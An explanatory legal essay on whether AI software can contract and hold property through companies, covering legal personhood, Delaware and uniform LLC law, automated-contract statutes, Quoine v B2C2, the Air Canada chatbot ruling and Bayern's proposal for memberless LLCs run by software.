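# Companies run by algorithms: memberless LLCs, DAOs and AI's legal capacity to own and contract

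## What must the law recognise before anyone can own or contract?

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, make a contract or go to court in its own name. A company can do all three. Since the mid-2010s, some lawyers have argued that software could therefore get nearly the same powers as a person by directing a company, perhaps even one with no human owners. Stan reported in *Delaware AIC* (2026) that a 2026 draft company law in Delaware would give an AI agent (software that carries out long tasks with little supervision) a legal entity through which to sign contracts, own property and be sued. Whether such arrangements work, and what they change, depends mostly on rules much older than AI.

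### Persons, natural and otherwise

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Human beings are natural persons, and the rest are entities such as corporations, trusts and governments. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle that commonly includes the ability to own property, to make contracts, and to sue and be sued in one's own name. The bundle varies between persons. A corporation can own a factory but cannot marry, for example, and Indian law gives some form of personality to temples. Forrest (2024), a former US federal judge, points out in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that the United States has never had a single definition of "person", and describes a history in which the law denied rights to many humans and granted them to corporations.

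Legal capacity, the power to own, contract and sue in one's own name, is the part of the bundle that matters most here. Being human has not always been enough to get it. In nineteenth-century America, the doctrine of coverture kept married women from owning property. The D.C. Circuit cited one of them, a Mrs. Terhune, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a copyright case about a machine-made picture. The Supreme Court had recognised her as the author of a book in 1892, but because she was married and could not own property, someone else had to hold the rights in it.

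Natural persons and entities also gain legal status in different ways. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law recognises natural persons but constitutes all others. A human being exists before the birth is registered, whereas a company exists because somebody filed a document and stops existing when the state cancels the record. They apply the same distinction to rivers, several of which are said to have become legal persons. On their reading, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and a legislature could abolish that organisation without affecting the river itself.

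If an AI program directs a company, the company is the legal person and owns the money in its account. The program remains property, which the company itself might own.

### Owners, managers and agents

A company can act only through people or other entities, and the law distinguishes them by role. An owner holds a stake in the business and usually has some say over it. A manager runs it from day to day. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and binds the principal to deals made within the agent's authority.

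The owner of a one-woman bakery may also be its manager and agent. In larger businesses, different people hold these roles, and entities can hold them too. For example, a corporation can own a limited liability company (LLC) that a second LLC manages. These chains of ownership and management can be long. Lawyers have generally assumed that each one ends with a human being, but that assumption is now in doubt.

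Agents and principals differ mostly in who is liable when something goes wrong. D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, gives the example of a dispute from British Columbia. In November 2022, a man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount later. This was not the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused his claim. The airline argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called the argument "remarkable", and ordered the airline to pay. D'Souza founded an AI company and has a thesis to promote, and a small-claims ruling binds no higher court, but the result is what one would expect under ordinary legal principles.

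The word "agent" is easily misunderstood in this subject. Engineers call a program an agent when it pursues goals over many steps, but in law an agent is normally a person with duties to the principal. Calling software an "AI agent" therefore does not change its legal position.

### What an LLC is made of

Most proposals for AI-run companies use the LLC, a US business form whose owners set most of the internal rules by private agreement. Delaware's version is the usual reference point.

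A Delaware LLC is easy to form. Under § 18-201 of the state's *Limited Liability Company Act*, one or more "authorized persons" sign a certificate of formation and file it with the state. The certificate must give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of a registered agent, who receives legal papers in Delaware. It need not name any owner. Once formed, the LLC is "a separate legal entity" until the state cancels the certificate. An English company must disclose more in return for the same protection. The Law Commission notes that it must identify its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts.

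The owners of an LLC are its *members*. The Delaware Code defines a domestic LLC as one "having 1 or more members", and both members and managers must be "persons". The definition of "person" includes natural persons, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and "any other individual or entity". It does not mention software, and "entity" there most naturally means something the law already treats as an entity. On the current text, then, an AI system can be neither a member nor a manager of a Delaware LLC, although another company can be both.

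By default, an LLC's members run the business and vote in proportion to their share of the profits, and decisions require more than half the vote. They may instead hand management to a *manager*, who may be an outsider. Unless the members agree differently, § 18-402 of the Delaware Code lets each member and each manager bind the company, so a supplier who signs a contract with either one has a contract with the LLC. Members and managers can also delegate their powers to others, and can do so irrevocably.

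The members' *operating agreement* sets almost everything else. It can be written, oral or implied, and it binds the company whether or not the company signs it. A sole member can make one alone. The agreement may require an outsider's consent to any change. Delaware's stated policy, in § 18-1101 of the Delaware Code, is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract and to the enforceability of these agreements. This policy is important to the arguments about AI because a court that takes it seriously will hesitate to strike down an arrangement merely for being unusual.

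*Limited liability* means that the company's debts are the company's alone. Under § 18-303 of the Delaware Code, a creditor whom the LLC cannot pay has no claim on a member or manager "solely by reason of" that position. Someone who invests $5,000 in an LLC that then loses $500,000 will ordinarily lose only the $5,000. Members are still liable for fraud they personally commit and for any company debt they agree to guarantee, as landlords and banks often ask them to do.

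An LLC can also be sued. The claimant delivers the papers to a manager or the registered agent in Delaware. If diligent attempts to do so fail, the claimant can deliver them to the Secretary of State instead, so a lawsuit can begin even when nobody at the company can be reached.

Every Delaware LLC must, however, give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person authorised to receive communications. This contact may be an employee or designated agent who neither owns nor controls the company. If the company names no contact, the registered agent may resign, and if the company then does not appoint a new registered agent in time, the state cancels its certificate.

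Finally, the law provides for an LLC's *dissolution*. An LLC lasts indefinitely unless its operating agreement sets an end date or a terminating event. Members can vote to dissolve it, and a court can order dissolution when the business can no longer practicably follow the agreement. Under § 18-801 of the Delaware Code, it also dissolves when no members remain, unless a replacement joins within a set period, normally 90 days. Whoever winds up the company then sells its assets and pays creditors before members. They must also provide for claims that have not yet surfaced but, on the facts known to the company, are likely to do so within ten years.

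### Why the law treats an AI system as a thing

Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law on AI and found that AI counts as an object everywhere the law has ruled on its status. When an object does something with legal consequences, courts look for a subject behind it, such as the manufacturer of a defective car or the owner of a dog that bites. Although the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* was named after the wine, the court was trying to reach whoever owned the casks.

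Some authorities have made gestures towards giving AI legal status. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia, and a Tokyo district gave an AI system "residency". The Law Commission reports that some commentators say both were done for publicity. Also in 2017, the European Parliament raised the idea of a new legal category for robots, but no further steps followed.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture, naming his "Creativity Machine" as sole author and himself as owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the D.C. Circuit ruled against him. The court reasoned that copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author under the Copyright Act must be able to own property. Transferring a copyright also takes a signature, which machines lack the legal capacity to give. The Act's provisions on machines and programs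 treat them as having an "owner" who has them serviced and repaired.

The judges were interpreting one statute. They added that no single one of these features is essential to authorship, which is why Mrs. Terhune could be an author, and they did not decide whether a legislature could give an AI system capacity to own. The ruling is good evidence of AI's status under existing law but weak evidence that the law must keep it that way.

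Much of the practical reason for the present rule is accountability. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so, as the Law Commission explains, a claimant has to find a person who can answer for it. That may be hard when one firm trained the model, another adapted it, a third built it into a product and a fourth used it. The Commission worries about "liability gaps", cases where no person is liable. It also accepts that the person who answers for an AI system may be artificial, such as a company.

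### A translation business

Suppose an AI agent sells translations online. A customer uploads a lease in Portuguese and pays $60 for an English version. The agent drafts the translation on computing power rented from a cloud provider, then pays a freelance translator to check the legal terms. None of this is technically exotic. Legally, though, the business has to:

- contract with the customer, which creates a right to the $60 and a duty to deliver a competent translation;
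- receive the money and own it afterwards;
- rent the computing power, running up a debt to the provider;
- hire the freelancer, and agree on pay, confidentiality and who owns the corrections;
- own whatever it accumulates, such as the web address, a glossary of legal terms and perhaps the software itself;
- pay its taxes;
- sue customers who do not pay, and answer in court if a mistranslated clause costs a tenant a deposit.

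After *Thaler*, a translation with no human author cannot have US copyright, whoever runs the business. A customer who buys one gets a service and a file, but no copyright in the translation.

The easy way to organise this today is for the human who set up the agent to do everything on the list in her own name. The agent is then her tool, and she is responsible for its mistakes. If she forms an LLC, the company replaces her in the contracts, and the tenant with the mistranslated lease can claim against the company's assets but ordinarily not against her house. Neither arrangement changes the AI system's legal status.

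She could then write into the operating agreement that the company will accept the orders, pay the bills and hire the freelancers that the software selects. The law professor Shawn Bayern built his argument on this step. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) starts from the premise that autonomous systems are not legal persons, but observes that agreements can direct what legal persons do. An enforceable agreement can give legal effect to a program's state, so that if the software's order book shows an acceptance, the company has accepted. His *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) goes further, arguing that LLC statutes can already give software the basic capabilities of personhood, such as contracting and owning. He acknowledges that the idea has met resistance, including from critics who expect courts to find some way of blocking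 it.

The founder's next decision matters a great deal. She may stay on as an owner with full power to overrule the software, keep a title but no power, or try to leave. Every act on the list needs a legal person, and the company is one. Does the AI need a human for these acts, or only an entity?

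## Can software make contracts or hold money without being a person?

Software already makes enormous numbers of contracts, and courts have never had to treat it as a person to enforce them. A ticket machine at a car park can sell parking without its owner present. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning explained that the machine's owner makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. The contract is between the customer and the owner. Modern statutes on automated contracts work in much the same way, although this reasoning is harder to apply when the machine chooses the terms.

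### Whom an automated contract binds

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a standard text that each state enacts for itself. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under the uniform wording, which appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with a human, and ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

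The program is still not a party to the contract, because the Act covers only dealings between two or more persons and treats a machine's output as the act of the person who uses the machine. If a shop's computer reorders stock when the shelves run low, the shop has placed the order, just as if a clerk had typed it. The intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine.

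The Act protects people from their own errors more than it protects businesses from their software's errors. Suppose a customer of the translation business described earlier wants one certified copy but types 11. If the website gave her no chance to catch the error, she can escape the contract by reporting it promptly and returning what she received, provided she has not benefited from it. If the business's software quotes $6 instead of $60, the business has no such right and must normally rely on the general law of mistake. This seems fair, since only the business can add a confirmation screen.

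The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that software might one day learn and rewrite its own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the law if that happened.

The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and published it with a guide in 2025 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It covers both predictable and unpredictable systems, and under Article 5 a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it.

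Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if that person did not know what the system was doing. A surprising outcome is not enough to change that. It may be unclear who the user is when a business rents a model from one firm and runs it on another firm's platform. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as at the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade.

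The guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". The drafters kept the word "decision" out of Article 5 so that nobody would infer that a system makes its own decisions. But under both the American Act and the Model Law, the person behind the tool can be a company instead of a human being.

### Why a program is not an agent in law

Agency law explains how one party's acts can bind another, but software cannot be an agent under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law. Principal and agent must both be persons and must both consent to the relationship, and the agent must accept the principal's control. A program cannot consent to anything or owe anyone a duty, and the Restatement's commentary treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it.

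The difference matters when an assistant or a program exceeds its instructions. Suppose the founder of the translation business tells a human assistant to pay freelancers no more than $50 a job, and the assistant hires one for $900. The founder may not be bound by the contract if she gave the freelancer no reason to think the assistant could spend that much. The freelancer could then sue the assistant for falsely claiming to have that authority. If a program makes the same deal, there is no assistant to sue, and the business must pay the $900 unless it persuades a court that the freelancer should have realised something was wrong.

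Treating the program as a tool puts most of the risk of its misbehaviour on the user. UNCITRAL starts from the same position but offers countries an optional exception in Article 8, which lets the user disown an action she could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known she did not expect it.

### Can a company agree to terms it has never seen?

Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, argues that the tool theory no longer describes the software. A calculator is a tool because its user knows what it will do. The owner of a trading program that learns from the market sets its goal but cannot predict what it will buy, so the program is more like an employee. Scholz is most concerned with "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning people cannot follow in advance, and sometimes not at all.

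Scholz objects that a company may not have assented to a contract made by its black-box algorithm. American contract law generally requires each party to show, by words or conduct, an intention to be bound by particular terms. A general wish to make some deal is too vague, which is why courts do not enforce agreements to agree. A company that deploys a black-box algorithm has arguably shown only that general wish. Scholz contrasts this with an agreement to pay the market price on a future date, in which the buyer has definitely chosen to buy without knowing the price. The company using the algorithm has left open even whether to buy.

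*Consideration*, the bargained-for exchange that makes a promise enforceable, presents a related difficulty. If programs did the bargaining on both sides, the parties themselves may not have bargained at all. Scholz concluded that black-box contracts were probably unenforceable under existing doctrine, and expected companies to argue this in court as soon as it suited them.

Under the agreements Bayern describes, which give legal effect to a program's state, the parties need not know in advance what the program will decide. People often agree to be bound by a decision that has not yet been made. Two business partners, for example, may agree that one will buy the other out at whatever price an accountant thinks fair. Neither knows the figure, but both have agreed to let the accountant choose it. Similarly, a company that promises to honour any order its system confirms has shown an intention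 definite enough to enforce.

Bayern's argument is strongest where an earlier agreement already gives effect to the program's output, as a trading platform's rules or an LLC's operating agreement can. Scholz's objection is stronger when the software approaches a stranger without such an agreement. Even then, the stranger sees an offer in the company's name, and contract law judges intention mostly by outward appearances. Section 14 and Article 5 also make it hard to challenge a contract merely because no human looked at it, though it can still fail on other grounds. Scholz reads the American Act more narrowly, because its purpose was to give electronic records the same standing as paper, not to rewrite the law on forming contracts.

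To keep these contracts from failing, she proposes that courts treat the algorithm as a "constructive agent", without making it a person, so that they can attribute knowledge and intention to the company as they would to a principal. The company would usually become bound by *ratification*, which means accepting a deal after learning of it. As evidence that it meant to be bound, a company could point to a second program that reported on the first in real time, insurance against unexpected behavior by the algorithm, or a human who approved each transaction.

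Ratification is poorly suited to fast automated trading, because a company that could wait to see how a trade turned out before accepting it would keep the good trades and reject the bad ones at the other side's expense. Insurance is also odd evidence that a company knew of any particular deal. Having a human approve every transaction would defeat much of the purpose of an autonomous business.

### Quoine v B2C2

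The Singapore Court of Appeal considered some of these ideas in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other people could trade. Its market-making program fetched prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

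Boonen's software based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. It could not run if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for selling one ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoins.

On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but, through an oversight, did not update its market-making program accordingly, and the program stopped placing new orders. By 19 April so few old orders were left that the exchange's system flagged two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine as at risk of not repaying. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins, compared with about 12 at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on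 a term that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. It argued that the two customers had believed they were buying at close to the market price, and that B2C2 had known or should have known this. But nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades when they happened.

The court held, by four to one, that the contracts were valid. They formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though neither side knew in advance that there would be a contract or what its terms would be. This supports Bayern's view of assent, at least for traders who have chosen to deal through algorithms. Because the software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the judges decided the question of knowledge by looking at what its programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting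 under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

The relevant period for judging the programmer's knowledge ran from the programming up to the moment of contract. So a programmer who discovers a mistake during that period and lets the software keep running to profit from it cannot rely on his earlier ignorance.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the fallback twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price unlikely, and there was no sign that he had considered customers with borrowed ether. The trial judge had found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also thought the customers' mistake did not qualify, because it was about how the exchange would behave and not about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract.

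According to the Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*, the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. The timing of the mistake would not matter. His test is closer than the majority's to how most people would react to a price 250 times too high.

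Mance's test would also be easier to apply to AI agents. The majority's reasoning depended on the software being deterministic, but an agent built on a language model may give different answers to the same request, and the people who trained it will usually know nothing about the deal. The majority also referred to the knowledge of the person "running the algorithm", so a court could consider what that person knew, provided someone was running it.

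UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind should count but left the matter to judges. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle it for AI agents. The Air Canada decision is of limited help because the chatbot in that case did not negotiate a contract. Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on their own rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May 2026.

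### Holding the key is not owning the money

Software can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, which can make money look like an easier case than contracts. A cryptocurrency is a shared ledger of balances. Spending a balance requires a private key, in effect a very long secret number, and anyone who has the key can sign a transfer. The computers that maintain the ledger check the signature, but not whether the signer is human or has any right to the money. The translation agent could generate its own key, collect payments from customers and pay any supplier that accepts cryptocurrency.

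This would give it control of the coins, which is different from *title*, or legal ownership. Title is a claim that courts will enforce against other people, including whoever currently has control. A parking attendant with the keys to a car can drive it away, but the owner can still go to court to get it back.

*Quoine* shows that one party can control an asset while another has the legal right to it. Quoine had the technical power to reverse the trades and did so within a day, breaching its contract. B2C2 had the better legal claim but did not get the bitcoins back. Their price had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge thought returning them would cause Quoine substantial hardship, which left B2C2 to seek damages.

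It is usually easy to tell who owns the coins in a program's wallet. If the founder set up the translation agent and is a party to its contracts, the payments are hers. But she might destroy her copy of the key, disown the business and form no company, while the software keeps trading. A court would then probably try to treat her, or whoever now runs the software or profits from it, as the owner and debtor, but the case is harder if the court can't find anyone to treat that way.

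If a hacker copies the key and empties the wallet, the police may still be able to prosecute, but the software cannot sue for the coins or ask a court to freeze them. If the coins legally counted as abandoned, the first person to take them might become their owner.

In the best-known theft from a program, there were people on both sides who could have gone to court. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. A hacker exploited a weakness in the code and drained about $50 million. As Scholz recounts, Ethereum's users disagreed about whether this was a wrong or simply the code working as written, and the network split into one ledger that undid the transfers and another that kept them. Scholz thought the code should bind the investors, so that the hacker could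 sue them if they withheld the money.

A program cannot go bankrupt. Suppose its wallet holds $10,000 and it has run up bills of $40,000 with a cloud provider and several freelancers. If a person or company owed this money, bankruptcy law could halt the individual claims, and a trustee could gather the assets and share them out. When a program owes it, the creditors it happens to pay first get their money, and the others may get nothing.

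Software that kept its coins on an exchange would be just as badly placed if the exchange failed, because it could not claim them in its own name, either under a trust or in contract. A customer whose coins the exchange holds on trust can generally take them out ahead of the exchange's creditors, while a customer with only a contractual claim has to claim alongside the other creditors. In *Quoine*, the trial judge found such a trust, reasoning that bitcoin was property because it was identifiable, transferable and reasonably stable. The Singapore Court of Appeal reversed him on the trust and left open whether bitcoin could be held on trust at all.

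In the United States, the government can seek forfeiture by suing the property itself, as it did with casks of wine in 1828. Owners who object have to come forward. A program has no standing to do this, and if no one else claimed its coins, the government would win by default. Collecting the coins could be harder, because a court order does not reveal the private key needed to move them. But the software runs on somebody's computers, which the police can seize, and it may need an exchange to turn its coins into dollars.

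If the agent pays a freelancer $900 in advance and she never delivers, it cannot sue her. It could instead lock the payment in a smart contract that releases the money only when a file arrives. This works well for simple exchanges, but a smart contract cannot reliably tell whether a translated lease is accurate. A freelancer who does the work and isn't paid has no one to sue either, even though she can see the money in the agent's wallet on the public ledger. Suppliers who understand this will want payment up front or will refuse to deal with the software at all.

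An LLC would supply the missing legal party, which could sue the thief or the freelancer, go bankrupt and contest a seizure. The software would still hold the key, but the money it spent would belong to the company. The founder would normally remain as the company's member, unless the company could exist without one.

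## Can an LLC exist with no members?

An LLC that loses its last member normally has a few months to find another before it must begin to close. Bayern argues that a founder can override this rule in advance, so that the company continues without an owner and software makes its decisions. He calls this a zero-member LLC. His argument is strongest under the uniform LLC act, the model for many state laws, and much weaker under Delaware's statute.

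### Bayern's technique

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that bought back all its own shares and carried on without shareholders. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, returned to the thought experiment because Bitcoin now let a program earn and spend money without a bank account. He imagined a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them. The network might undercut competitors because it would not need to make a profit. A programmer might build it for the challenge, or future customers might fund it at the start.

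Corporations are less suitable for this than LLCs. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* notes that the widely used Model Business Corporation Act requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* draws the same contrast, noting that other kinds of firms may have any legal person as a manager. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a manager. In Bayern's approach, the operating agreement instead requires the company to do whatever the software decides.

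Suppose the founder of the translation business follows his instructions. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company accepts the orders and pays the bills that the translation agent selects. She transfers the software, the web address and $20,000 to the company, and then withdraws as a member.

Bayern relies mainly on the uniform act, which dates from 2006. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014) contains the current version, with amendments up to 2013 and the drafters' comments. States appoint the Commission's lawyers to write model statutes, and each state decides whether to enact them and may change the wording. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) counted more than twenty states whose LLC laws are based on the uniform act.

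For the founder's company to work as planned, six things must be true:

1. One person can form an LLC and be its only member. The uniform act's definition of an operating agreement, which the law firm KEYTLaw reproduces, covers an agreement of all the members, "including a sole member".
2. The operating agreement can commit the company to follow the software. Under the 2006 text, the agreement may govern "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities".
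3. The company can own the software and whatever else the business needs. The act allows members to contribute "property".
4. The sole member can leave. Under § 601, a member has "the power to dissociate as a member at any time".
5. The company can survive without her. Under § 701, it dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members", but the agreement can change this.
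6. Other states will recognise the company if its home state does.

### Putting software in charge

Nobody now doubts that an LLC can have a sole owner. An agreement to follow software is less familiar, but Bayern points out that businesses already pay their owners using formulas that a computer calculates and no owner fully understands. The payments are still enforceable if the operating agreement makes them so. The founder's agreement extends the same principle from one calculation to all of the company's decisions.

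The software's decisions must be *verifiable*, meaning that a court can establish what they were, but they need not be predictable. A reliable log showing that the agent accepted a $60 order would be enough, even if the agent might have refused the same order a minute later. Bayern also answers Scholz's concern about promises that leave everything to an algorithm, arguing that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that the founder can make hers as specific as necessary.

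*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) makes the main case against the technique. According to Bayern, one of Scherer's objections is that the uniform act lets only members and managers run an LLC. Bayern replies that the act defines a "member-managed" LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still fits the definition.

This is a good answer to an argument about definitions, but a bank or supplier still needs to know who can act for the company. For most contracts, the statutes on automated transactions resolve this by treating the program's output as the company's own act. Where a document needs a human signature, the operating agreement can authorise an employee or a lawyer, neither of whom has to be a member.

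Transferring property to an LLC is routine, but a founder with debts may have trouble. If she owes creditors $80,000 and puts her last $20,000 into the company, they can ask a court to undo the transfer. The Uniform Law Commission's comments also leave room for a "reverse pierce", in which a court makes a company pay its owner's debt. The LLC also doesn't protect her from liability for her own carelessness. Bayern accepts that someone who sets an unreasonably dangerous system in motion can be personally liable for the harm, even if she forms a company first.

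### Can the last member leave?

The founder can leave, but the uniform act's default rules make it "wrongful" for a member to withdraw before the company has finished winding up. The company, now run by the software, could then claim damages from her for any loss her departure caused. She can avoid this by writing permission to leave into the agreement.

Lawyers do not entirely agree on how far a member's right to leave an LLC extends. In an exchange recorded in New York Business Divorce's *Does an LLC Member Have Absolute Power to Withdraw from the LLC* (2020), attorney Jay Adkisson thought a member could probably end the relationship at any time by repudiating the agreement, though she might have to pay for the breach. Daniel Kleinberger, who helped draft the uniform act, pointed out that under the act's default rule a departing member keeps her economic rights.

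The founder would become a *transferee*, someone who has no vote but still receives a share of any money the company pays out. If the company has no members, transferees with rights to most of those payments can bring in a new member during the 90 days. If the company dissolves and nobody winds it up, a transferee can ask a court to appoint someone to do so. When the founder dies, her rights pass to her estate.

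A founder who wants the company to be free of her and her heirs must therefore deal with her economic rights as well as her membership. The agreement can, for instance, provide that those rights end when she withdraws. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* notes that an agreement can override the rule that gives former members a share of distributions.

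### The 90-day rule

If the founder leaves on 1 March and the agreement doesn't cover this, the company has until the end of May to find a new member. If it finds none, it dissolves and must pay its debts, distribute what is left and close.

Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is a default rule, which an operating agreement can replace. The uniform act lists the rules that an agreement may not override. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. He concludes that setting up a perpetual LLC with no members is "remarkably straightforward", but concedes that leaving the 90-day rule off the list might have been an oversight.

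The current version of the act makes an oversight less likely. In their comment on § 701, the drafters describe all the grounds for dissolution as "default rules", except dissolution by a court or the state, and add that agreements commonly vary these grounds. Comments are not law, but courts often use them to interpret uniform acts. This one directly supports Bayern, because it appears to let the founder write in the agreement that the company will not dissolve for lack of members.

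Bayern has the better argument on the text of the uniform act, though a narrower reading is possible. The drafters may have been thinking only of agreements that extend the 90-day limit, for example to 180 days. An extension gives a company longer to find a new member, whereas removing the limit means it never needs one. The 2013 version of § 701 also contains a procedure for bringing in a replacement, which was not in the sentence that Bayern quoted in 2014. This procedure suggests that the drafters regarded a company without members as a problem to fix. But it is itself part of the default rule, and neither § 701 nor the comment limits how far an agreement may depart from that rule.

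Bayern also has a less convincing fallback argument. He points out that dissolution does not end a company's existence, and that winding up can take years, during which software could run the company. A dissolved company can own property, go to court and keep its business going "for a reasonable time", but under § 702 it continues "only for the purpose of winding up". There is no fixed deadline, but a translation business still looking for new customers five years after dissolution would be hard to describe as winding up.

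### Delaware and New York

Delaware's rule is stricter. Under § 18-801 of the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", with two exceptions. The last member's personal representative may agree to continue the company and either join it or name someone else who will, or a new member may join under a clause of the operating agreement written for that situation. Both exceptions require a new member, whom the law treats as having joined when the last member left.

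The agreement can replace the usual 90 days with another period. A founder might choose 500 years, but someone would still have to join the company within that time. Until someone did, nobody dealing with the company could be sure that it had not dissolved on the day the founder left.

The wording of the neighbouring paragraph also counts against Bayern. Delaware's paragraph on dissolution by a two-thirds vote of the members begins with "unless otherwise provided" in the agreement, but the paragraph on companies without members does not. A court would probably infer that an agreement can change the deadline and method for finding a new member, but can't remove the need for one.

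The founder's lawyer could cite Delaware's policy of giving maximum effect to freedom of contract. She could also try § 18-806, which allows an LLC agreement to specify how to revoke a dissolution, and write a clause letting the software revoke it. But when a company has lost its last member, the statute's own revocation procedure requires admitting a new member. A Delaware court would have good reason to treat the clause as an attempt to avoid that requirement.

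New York is harder to assess. Bayern quotes its statute as allowing a company without members to last for 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". He reads this as express permission for a memberless company. But Delaware's statute uses almost the same words to set a deadline for admitting a new member. If New York's courts read them the same way, a founder who chose a very long period would only postpone having to admit a member.

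Virginia may be a better choice. According to Bayern, its statute allows someone to create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave.

### Is one state enough?

A founder who lives in Delaware can form a company in another state. Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, which the US Supreme Court described in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal organisation, including who its members are. Bayern argues that if one state's law allows an LLC to have no members, that LLC can do business in the other states.

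A memberless LLC would ordinarily have to register in each state where it operated. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* notes that many companies fail to register and face few consequences, except that they cannot sue in the state's courts until they do. Registration does not usually affect a company's internal arrangements.

The doctrine protects the company's status better than its assets. Most courts hold that they cannot dissolve a company from another state, but the Uniform Law Commission's comments cite a 1965 decision in which California's courts took charge of winding up a Delaware corporation. A company without members would also have to obey the ordinary laws of every state where it did business. Still, Bayern is right that he needs only one state whose statute permits the arrangement and whose courts agree.

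### Did lawmakers intend this?

According to Bayern, Scherer's main legal argument comes from definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". On this view, "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", whatever its operating agreement provides. New York's statute also refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer called a "legislative Freudian slip" and took as a sign that lawmakers expected humans to be in control.

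Bayern has good replies to both points. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute elsewhere expressly deals with companies that have no members. The Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters since 1953 not to put substantive rules in definitions. New York has also let one company manage another for decades, so the pronouns "him or her" cannot limit the manager's job to human beings.

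He adds that some statutes provide for companies that start with no members. The 2006 version of the uniform act recognised "shelf" LLCs, which a lawyer forms in advance and keeps until a client needs one. Minnesota's statute provides for a company that has an operating agreement before it has any members.

These examples do not fully support Bayern's argument. A shelf company lacks members only until its first owner acquires it, and it normally has no business to run in the meantime. His 2014 paper gives the example of a family LLC whose last parent has died and whose children have thirty days to decide whether to join. In both cases, everyone expects the gap to be temporary. Lawmakers who provided for such situations did not necessarily mean to let a company trade without owners for a century.

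Bayern answers that business law has often permitted arrangements its drafters did not foresee. In 1938 one commentator could find hardly any legal authority for a corporation with a single owner, and in 1953 another doubted that lawmakers had ever intended to allow one. One-person companies are now common. Bayern thought the law was moving towards accommodating software as well, and cited a 2018 Vermont statute that lets certain LLCs govern themselves "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

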